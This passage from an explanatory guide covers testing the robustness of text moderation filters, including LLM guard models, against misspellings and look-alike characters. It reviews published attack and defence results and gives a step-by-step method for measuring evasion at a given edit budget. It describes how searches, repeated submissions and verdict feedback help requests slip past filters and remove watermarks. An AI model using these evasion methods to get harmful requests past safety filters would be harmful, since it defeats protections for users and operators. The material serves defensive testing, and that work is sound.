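Harmless words with similar spellings also move closer together. The researchers expect "probable" and "provable" to get the same list of scores, and count 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like". Approximate keyword matching has the same problem with short words. Inserted spaces are another weakness. When random spaces split dictionary words, the average embedding of the pieces was about as far from the original word's embedding as an unrelated word's would be.

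The researchers also cleaned the posts by replacing look-alike characters and removing repeated separators, which undoes all five insertions in "r-a-f-f-l-e" at once. They then altered every word of three or more letters in the test posts, choosing at random among ten kinds of change. The scores below give the chance that a random post begging for engagement ranks above a random other post.

| Classifier | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
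|---|---|---|
| New embeddings with cleaning rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| FastText with cleaning rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| FastText alone | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| BERT with cleaning rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| BERT alone | 0.713 | 0.612 |

In the paper's summary, the new method's score falls from 0.70 on unaltered posts to 0.67 on altered ones, while the older kind of embedding falls from 0.76 to 0.64. However, only the new method used the cleaning rules in that comparison. With the same rules, FastText scored higher than the new method on both sets of posts, though its score fell slightly more.

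Most of the improvement came from the rules, which did not lower any score on unaltered posts. But Bhalerao and colleagues had designed them for five of the ten kinds of change in the test. An attacker would choose from the other five, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far the rules raise D(x).

### Recovering damaged words

A more recent approach uses a language model to restore the original words. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested this on 7,911 English words, altered to sound the same, look the same or resemble typing errors. Five people and several models tried to name the original word without seeing it in a sentence.

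| Reader | Sound-alike | Typing errors | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Aspell, an ordinary spell checker | 65.8% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.4% | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| ByT5, trained on the same kind of change | 65.9% | 45.4% | 78.9% |
| ByT5, trained on the other two kinds | 46.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% |

After training on look-alike words, ByT5, a model with only 580 million parameters that reads text one byte at a time, beat both GPT-4 and the human readers at recovering them. Without that training, it recovered fewer than a quarter.

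The researchers then used ByT5 to protect Mistral 7B, which they had instructed to recognise hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Mistral's ranking score, the same measure used in the Facebook experiment, fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when half the words in each comment had look-alike characters. ByT5 raised the score to 0.77, recovering 80% of the loss.

This defence handles only words with characters outside the basic English set. Typing errors in half the words had lowered Mistral's score to 0.67, and ByT5's check would miss most of those errors. The restriction protects ordinary English from unnecessary corrections, but not other languages. For example, nearly every word of a Russian comment would go to a model trained to turn strange spellings into English words.

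Context helps models recover some damaged words. Llama 2 13B recovered about half of the look-alike words it had failed on in isolation when they appeared in a paragraph. Sometimes context is essential. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, give the example of "duck", which can be a bird or a disguised swear word. A spell checker that looks at single words cannot tell which, because "duck" is spelled correctly.

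Moffett and Dhingra could not determine how much of GPT-4's success came from the model itself, because they could not see any text cleaning that OpenAI might do first. Outsiders testing any hosted filter face the same uncertainty if its operator does not describe the preprocessing. The evasion distance they measure applies to the whole service, and it may change if the operator alters a cleaning rule but not the model.

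### Training on altered text

Operators can also leave the text unchanged and use adversarial training, which searches for edits that mislead the classifier and then trains it on the edited texts with their correct labels. Pruthi and colleagues found that this raised BERT's accuracy after one edit by only 1.2 percentage points and lowered its accuracy after two edits by 4.4 points. The models learned their training examples well but failed when the attacker altered words that had not been altered in training.

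Abad Rocamora and colleagues got much better results when they ran Charmer during training with a budget of one edit. They also trained BERT with TextGrad, which searches for word changes. The last column combines the first two to give the approximate share of all reviews that BERT still classified correctly after Charmer's one-edit search.

| Training | Accuracy before edits | Success of one-edit search | Success of word changes | Still correct after one-edit search |
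|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% | 33% |
| With character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% | 69% |
| With word changes | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% | 26% |

Training with character edits more than doubled the share of reviews that survived one edit, but gave no protection against word changes. Training with word changes raised the success rate of character edits by 3.32 percentage points, but the result varied by 4.87 points between training runs, so the increase could be chance. It is safer to conclude that training with word changes did not help against character edits.

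The researchers tested the classifier with the same search they had trained it on, so a different search might find more weaknesses. The table also covers only one edit. If the classifier gets most of the surviving reviews wrong after a second edit, the training has done little more than make the attacker use one extra edit.

Kurita and colleagues altered words associated with toxicity in Wikipedia comments by scrambling letters, substituting look-alike characters or replacing words with others of similar spelling. These changes reduced the share of toxic comments that BERT found from 91.4% to 60.8%. Training on comments altered in the same way raised it to 69.7%. Training on damaged text can also lead a filter to block more harmless text.

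In a related run, Kurita and colleagues trained BERT on comments with both altered words and added harmless phrases, then tested it on clean comments. The model found 90.4% of the toxic comments, nearly as many as before, but its F1 score fell from 0.685 to 0.653. These figures imply that the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 55% to 51%. The training also required guessing which words attackers would alter, and attackers can choose others.

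### Varying how words split

A developer can also vary the tokens without changing any letters. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one fixed way, although its vocabulary allows other splits. "Revolution" may be a single token, but the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. Training on varied splits teaches the model that these sequences are equivalent.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, a search for the most damaging ways to split text into tokens lowered a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After fine-tuning on varied splits, the same model kept 69.6% accuracy under this attack. The questions were about words and their letters, not harmful content.

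Those attacks all have a Levenshtein distance of zero, since the text never changes. Someone who can only send text to a filter can't carry them out, because the filter's own tokeniser splits the text. The benefit for moderation would be indirect. A model trained on many examples of "doctor" in pieces may handle "doctro" better. The attack results don't show whether that would add even one edit to D(x).

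## Setting and reporting an edit budget in a robustness test

An operator has to run the same test before and after adding a spelling corrector or retraining a filter to learn whether the change raised the minimum evasion distances. The operator makes most of the choices that affect the result before the search starts, and should write them down then, because it is tempting to pick an edit budget that makes the filter look good after seeing the results.

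### The steps of a test

1. Fix the filter: the model version, the threshold, the cleaning steps, and whether a message sent to human review counts as passing.
2. Collect harmful requests and run them unedited. The ones that the filter blocks go into the edit test. Report the rest as missed at zero edits.
3. List the edits the attacker may make and the alphabet they may draw on, and state whether one character means a byte, a code point or a visible character.
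4. Choose several values of k, and a limit on how many texts the search may submit to the filter for each request.
5. Search for the fewest edits that get each request through.
6. Have people check what the passing text says. If it no longer makes the original request, continue the search for that request.
7. Make the same kinds of edits to harmless messages and count how many the filter blocks.
8. Report the share of requests evaded at every k.

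A filter can miss a large share of abusive messages at zero edits. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei. Google's service flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive English messages before any alteration, while Huawei's flagged only 598 of 1,515 Chinese ones. The researchers altered only the flagged messages, so the evasion rates for Huawei's service exclude the 61% it had already missed.

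The choice of alphabet can matter more than k. In the tests of robust encodings in the previous section, letting the attacker use characters other than lower-case letters raised the attack's success rate from about 1% to 98%. A larger alphabet also makes the search longer. With 100 symbols instead of 27, the number of texts within one edit of a 60-character request rises from about 3,200 to about 12,000.

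At k = 1, the tester can check every text within one edit of each request. With the smaller alphabet, two hundred requests of 60 characters have about 640,000 neighbours at one edit, and a guard model that handles 50 texts a second would check them in under four hours. Larger budgets need a search method such as Charmer, which has to run against the complete filter, including its cleaning steps. For the few kinds of model that allow a proof, a certified radius also gives a lower bound on the number of edits needed to change the model's decision.

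Automatic similarity scores can't replace the human check. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark of attacks on classifiers that detect unreliable text, such as propaganda and rumours. They read the 20 altered texts with the best automatic scores in each of four tasks. In 14 of the 80 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumour threads.

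### Two hundred blocked requests

Suppose the community site tests its gambling filter on 200 requests that the filter blocks. The search gets 30 of them through with one edit, another 40 with two, another 35 with three, and another 25 with four or five. It doesn't get the remaining 70 through within five edits.

| Edits allowed (k) | Newly evaded | Evaded in total | Share of all 200 | 95% interval |
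|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 35% | 28.7% to 41.8% |
| 3 | 35 | 105 | 52.5% | 45.6% to 59.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 130 | 65% | 58.2% to 71.3% |

The median is 3 edits, because the 100th and 101st of the 200 requests, sorted by number of edits, both took three. A better search might find evasions with fewer edits, so the true median for these requests is at most 3.

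The intervals show how far the shares might differ in a much larger set of similar requests. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.15 and n = 200, this gives 10.7% to 20.6%. The interval at three edits includes 50%, so the median for the larger set could also be above 3. The formula assumes that the requests are independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater if 50 of the 200 were copies of one advertisement with different dates. The formula also doesn't account for evasions that the search missed.

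The human check can move a request to a higher edit count on the curve. Suppose five of the 30 texts that passed at one edit turn out to be harmless questions, like the one about carrots, and the search then finds valid evasions for those five requests at two edits. The share at k = 1 falls to 12.5%, and the share at k = 2 stays at 35%.

The 70 requests that the search never got past the filter have to stay in the denominator. Without them, the table would show 23% evaded at one edit and 100% at five, and the median would be 2. The average number of edits among the successes, about 2.5 here, is even more misleading. Suppose the operator improves the filter so that it blocks the 60 requests that took three to five edits. The share evaded at five edits drops from 65% to 35%, but the average among successes also drops to about 1.6, which wrongly suggests that the filter has become easier to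 evade.

A study of watermarks shows how to draw such a curve. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its text so that a detector can recognise it later. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) altered each watermarked text at five strengths and recorded the smallest distortion that changed the detector's decision, or infinity if the decision never changed. For every distortion d, the curve gives the share of all texts for which the decision changed at d or less, so it stays below 100% if the decision never changes for some texts.

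Their distortion measure compares texts with a language model instead of counting edits, but the same method works with edit counts. In one of their tests, attackers who could see the public detector's score for every token replaced words to remove the watermark. Nearly all of the texts got past that detector with little distortion. When the texts also had to pass a second, private test, the share that passed levelled off near 40%.

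In the gambling example, the 70 requests counted as "more than 5" have no exact value, so an average over all 200 can't be calculated. The median can still be calculated if the search gets more than half of the requests past the filter, because it depends only on the order of the results.

### Edits as a share of the length

Five edits can make a short message unreadable and go unnoticed in a long article, so some tests divide the number of edits by the length. Przybyła and colleagues use a character score of

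1 − L/max(m, n),

where L is the Levenshtein distance and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. A score of 1 means that the texts are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Changing "raffle" to "rafle" in "Our raffle is on Friday" gives a similarity score of 1 − 1/23, or 0.957. The same change in a 2,000-character newsletter gives 0.9995. If the filter's decision depends on the word "raffle", the edit helps the attacker equally in both cases. A budget of 5% of the characters would allow one edit in the short message and 100 in the newsletter, enough to misspell "raffle" and every other gambling term in it.

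In the benchmark's results, DeepWordBug's successful attacks on news articles had an average character score of 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.96 on single sentences. The rounded score for a 5,000-character article is the same for one edit as for ten, because even ten edits give 0.998.

Dividing the number of edits by text length makes more sense when the evidence a filter relies on is spread over the whole text, since a longer text then usually needs more edits to change the filter's decision. Testers rarely know in advance whether the evidence is spread out, so reporting the plain number of edits, with separate curves for short and long requests, is safer.

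Przybyła and colleagues grade similarity instead of setting a maximum number of changes, because no fixed limit guarantees that a text keeps its label. They calculate an overall score by multiplying three numbers: 1 if the decision changed or 0 if it didn't, a score for similarity of meaning, and the character score. They then average the overall score across all texts, counting failures as zero.

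A product of this kind can hide large differences between results. DeepWordBug scored 0.25 on news articles, where it changed 33% of the decisions with an average meaning score of 0.78. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces whole words, also scored 0.25 on rumours, where it changed 62% of the decisions with an average meaning score of 0.42. A filter operator would respond differently to a few good evasions than to many doubtful ones.

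### Edits and attempts

An edit budget limits how far the final text may be from the original, but not how many texts the attacker may try. Suppose 32 of the 3,207 possible single edits to a request get it past the filter. A random edit then has about a 1% chance of working, so a request with one accidental typo will almost certainly stay blocked. But an attacker can keep trying random single edits to the original request without exceeding a budget of one edit. The probability of success within n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

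This calculation applies to a single request whose chance of success per try is known, and an average over many requests can't replace that chance. If half of the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half can't get through at all, the average is also 1%, but 300 tries at each request will get only about 50% of them through, not 95%. The tester should therefore record, for each request, how many texts the search submitted before it succeeded.

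Search methods vary widely in how many texts they submit. In Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark, DeepWordBug submitted an average of 27 texts for each propaganda sentence and 391 for each news article. A genetic search, which keeps recombining its most promising texts, submitted an average of 887 and 1,741. The benchmark reports these averages but sets no limit, because services differ in how many submissions they allow.

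Milis and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker when the edit budget stays the same. In both columns of this table, the attacker chose words to replace without seeing any scores. In the last column, the attacker also got a yes-or-no result from the public detector after each edit and stopped as soon as it no longer detected the watermark.

| Share of words the attacker may change | Success without feedback | Success with a verdict after each edit |
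|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 72.6% |
| 40% | 91.8% | 99.1% |

The attacker with feedback also distorted the texts less. A filter's verdicts could help an attacker in the same way, so a test result has to state both the edit budget and the submission limit, for example "35% of requests evaded with at most two edits and 1,000 submissions per request". With a limit of 300 submissions, the evasion rate for the same filter might be lower.

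Operators can restrict submissions per account, so a low limit on submissions in the test is realistic for some services. But people can open several accounts, or prepare their edits on a substitute classifier that they can query without limit. A report should therefore give the result for a small number of submissions alongside the result for a thorough search.

### Harmless messages with the same misspellings

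A filter that blocked every message with an unusual spelling would do very well in the edit test, but it would also block harmless messages from people who type carelessly, write in a second language or have dyslexia. The usual false positive rate doesn't reveal this if the harmless test messages are all spelled correctly.

David and colleagues cite a finding that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. Suppose a filter blocks 1% of harmless messages with correct spelling and 4% of those with misspellings. If 40% of harmless messages contain misspellings, the overall false positive rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%, more than twice the 1% measured on clean text. People who often misspell words would have harmless messages blocked up to four times as often as careful typists.

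*SinoGlyphBench* applies the same alterations to harmful Chinese posts, harmless ones, and some too ambiguous to label. Across 12 models, the share of harmful posts missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts wrongly flagged rose by 4.7. A test on harmful posts alone would not have detected the increase in wrong flags.

Typos can make a filter miss malicious messages or flag harmless ones. The balance between these errors differs between filters, so an operator can't assume that typos affect both kinds of message equally. In David and colleagues' test of a classifier that reads a language model's internal state, typos pushed malicious messages below the threshold more readily than they pushed harmless ones above it.

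*SinoGlyphBench* also controls for which words are altered. Each post has one version with characters altered only in the words that decide the label, one with characters altered only in the rest of the text, and one with both. In a subset of 157 posts where the two parts had equal numbers of alterable characters, altering the deciding words did more harm than altering the rest, which is one more reason not to rely on randomly scattered typos.

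False positives matter most after retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained a BERT abuse classifier on its original data plus 300 altered messages that had got past it. Before retraining, up to 81.4% of altered toxic messages got through, depending on the kind of change. Afterwards, at most 5.9% did, and accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. But all 300 added messages were labelled toxic, so the model may partly have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. The reported measures would not detect this, because they cover only altered toxic messages and unaltered text. Testing the model on a few hundred misspelled harmless messages would have shown whether it wrongly flagged them.

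*Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes safety classifiers for Polish, reports both detection and false alarms on text with 15 kinds of alteration. The larger current model assigned 68.6% of the harm labels that applied and correctly withheld 96.6% of those that didn't. These are percentages of labels, not messages, so an operator would still have to work out how many harmless messages the filter would block.

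Testers should give the harmless messages random or observed misspellings instead of searching for the worst ones, because no attacker writes these messages. The kinds and number of edits should match those used on the harmful messages. The harmless sample should also include some messages close to the blocked topic, such as a complaint about gambling advertisements or a question about the rules for a school raffle.

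### Where the altered texts come from

Testers use ready-made alterations as well as texts generated by a search. Ready-made alterations take less computation, can be used without access to the filter's scores, and can show how real users alter text.

*MTTM* uses rules to alter text. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese from four sources. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and found that the writers had deliberately altered 121 of these to get past moderation. The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds, including look-alike characters, similar-sounding words, abbreviations and added harmless sentences, and wrote a program for each. They then checked whether flagged messages were still flagged after the change. This method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, doesn't require labeling each altered text, because the verdict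 should stay the same if the meaning does.

Two annotators rated 1,100 of the altered texts from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.51 for whether a text was still toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it. The share of altered messages that got through reached 83.9% for Google's service, 82.5% for Huawei's and 52.2% for Baidu's, although the paper's summary gives 51% for Baidu. Some kinds of change never worked on some services, probably because those services clean up unusual characters first. These results are several years old and may not describe the current services.

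The *MTTM* rates can't be placed on an edit curve because the programs altered every word in a message that appeared on a list of 20 typical words for its collection, however many edits that took. When the researchers altered only half of those words, far fewer messages got past the filters, so the number of edits mattered. The programs also tried each kind of change only once per message, and a search would probably have found more evasions.

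Rules for altering words produce many spellings that people rarely use. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million human-written texts. They also searched online for the spellings that TextBugger, an automatic attack, generates for offensive words. Of 244 variants of five common words, 51.6% appeared in the comments of at least 50 Reddit users, but only 7.1% of about 152,000 variants of a longer list of words appeared in 34 million comments on news sites.

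Human-written spellings make a test more realistic but not necessarily stricter. An attacker can use a spelling that nobody has used before, and a program may well find one that works better. The human collection adds evidence about which edits the filter will encounter in practice.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set from these spellings. They took toxic comments from a public collection, found the word that most affected a BERT classifier's output, and replaced it with a variant from the collection of human spellings. Crowd workers compared the altered sentences with the originals, and 1,339 of the 2,120 sentences passed the checks. With a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective service flagged 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the altered ones. BERT flagged 55.7% of the altered ones.

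Each sentence has only one altered word, which makes the result easier to interpret than *MTTM*'s. But one altered word may contain several edits, since people often repeat a letter many times. The sentences are also all toxic, so to measure false positives, a tester would have to add harmless sentences and alter them in the same way.

Tran's *perturber* library lets different laboratories make exactly the same alterations. It offers 68 named changes in 11 families. Some of them, such as paraphrases, use a language model and may give a different result each time. For the other 63, the result depends only on the text, the name of the change, its settings and a seed number that fixes the random choices. In Tran's checks, all 63 gave identical results over 20 repetitions with each of five seeds. Anyone can recreate these altered texts exactly if the report lists the inputs. The report also needs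 to give the order of the changes, because capitalising words and then joining them gives a different text from joining them first.

Tran also gives an example of why a test should track individual texts. When one of the library's changes swapped easily confused words in a set of exam questions, about 50 answers changed on each model. Each model's accuracy hardly changed, because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

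The library doesn't search for damaging edits or enforce an edit budget, and a single change it makes may alter many characters, so the tester has to compute each altered text's Levenshtein distance from the original. The library is probably best used for the test on harmless messages and for quick checks after each update, while a search produces the evasion curve.

### Choosing k

The values of k should cover the number of edits users already make and extend somewhat beyond it. David and colleagues' set of ordinary slips is a reasonable guide to accidental edits. It combines up to five kinds of slip, such as hitting a neighbouring key or getting a full stop wrong, for a total of one to five edits per message. A filter that people use every day should handle that many random edits, so the test should include k = 5 even if the operator expects no attackers.

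For deliberate evasion, the best source for setting the edit budget k is the operator's own record. Moderators can collect altered messages that users reported, write out the plain version of each, and compute the distance between the two. If 58 of 100 such messages are one edit from the plain version, 24 are two edits away and nine are three edits away, then k = 2 covers 82% of the known evasions and k = 3 covers 91%.

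The record of past evasions is biased towards small edit counts, because nobody has a reason to make two edits when one is enough to get past the current filter. After the operator fixes that weakness, people will start making more. The record also leaves out successful evasions that nobody reported. The operator should therefore test at least a few edits beyond the largest count that is common in the record.

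Counting edits per word can also mislead, because a message may contain several words that the filter recognises. Le and colleagues usually accepted a spelling as a variant of a word only if it was one edit away and sounded similar, because looser limits brought in more words with other meanings. But if an advertisement has four gambling terms and each needs one edit, a test that allows only two edits in the whole message (k = 2) will miss the evasion.

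Some distances in the record will be large for trivial reasons. "Raffffffle" is four edits from "raffle", and a message in full-width letters may be 50 edits from the plain version. If the filter already reduces repeated letters and converts full-width ones, these edits don't help the attacker. Operators should compute each distance twice, once for the message as sent and once for the cleaned text, and choose k for the test from the messages that still differ from the plain version after cleaning. The kind of rewriting that Jian and colleagues tested needs a separate test, since no practical k covers it.

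### When a pass is good enough

"The filter passed at k = 2" means little unless the operator decided before the test what would count as a pass. A usable rule limits both evasions and false positives. The gambling site might require that the upper end of the 95% interval for the evasion rate at k = 1 be below 5%, with up to 1,000 submissions per request, and that the filter block no more than 2% of misspelled harmless messages.

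With 200 requests, the site could then accept at most three evasions, because three give an upper end of 4.3% and four give just over 5%. The filter in the example had 30. Even if the search finds no evasions among 200 requests, the upper end is 1.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,800 requests with no evasions.

A filter can also pass because the search is too weak to find evasions. The tester can check this by running the same search on a filter with a known weakness, such as the previous version without its spelling corrector. If the search finds few evasions there too, the pass is probably due to the weak search.

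How low the limit should be depends on how much harm an evasion can do. A raffle advertisement that gets through will annoy people until someone reports it, so a filter that stops most one-edit attempts may be worth deploying even if five edits defeat it. If one success could do serious harm, a 1.9% upper limit is far too high for a filter working alone, and the operator needs other safeguards behind it. A filter that fails the rule may still be worth deploying if it does better on the same requests than the filter it replaces and blocks no more harmless messages.

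A passing result applies only to the version of the filter that was tested, and a newer model isn't necessarily harder to evade. In the fact-checking task of Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark, the best attack on Gemma 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 27% higher than the best attack on the much smaller BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text.

Old test texts can also make a filter look more robust than it is. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from earlier studies to Perspective. The sentences had originally scored between 0.07 and 0.27 after alteration, but they now scored between 0.55 and 0.88, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught all four. The human-written spellings in *NoisyHate*, however, still reduced the share of toxic sentences that Perspective caught by 14 percentage points. An operator who reuses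 one published set of misspellings may end up measuring whether the vendor has seen it, so each round of testing needs some new requests and a fresh search.
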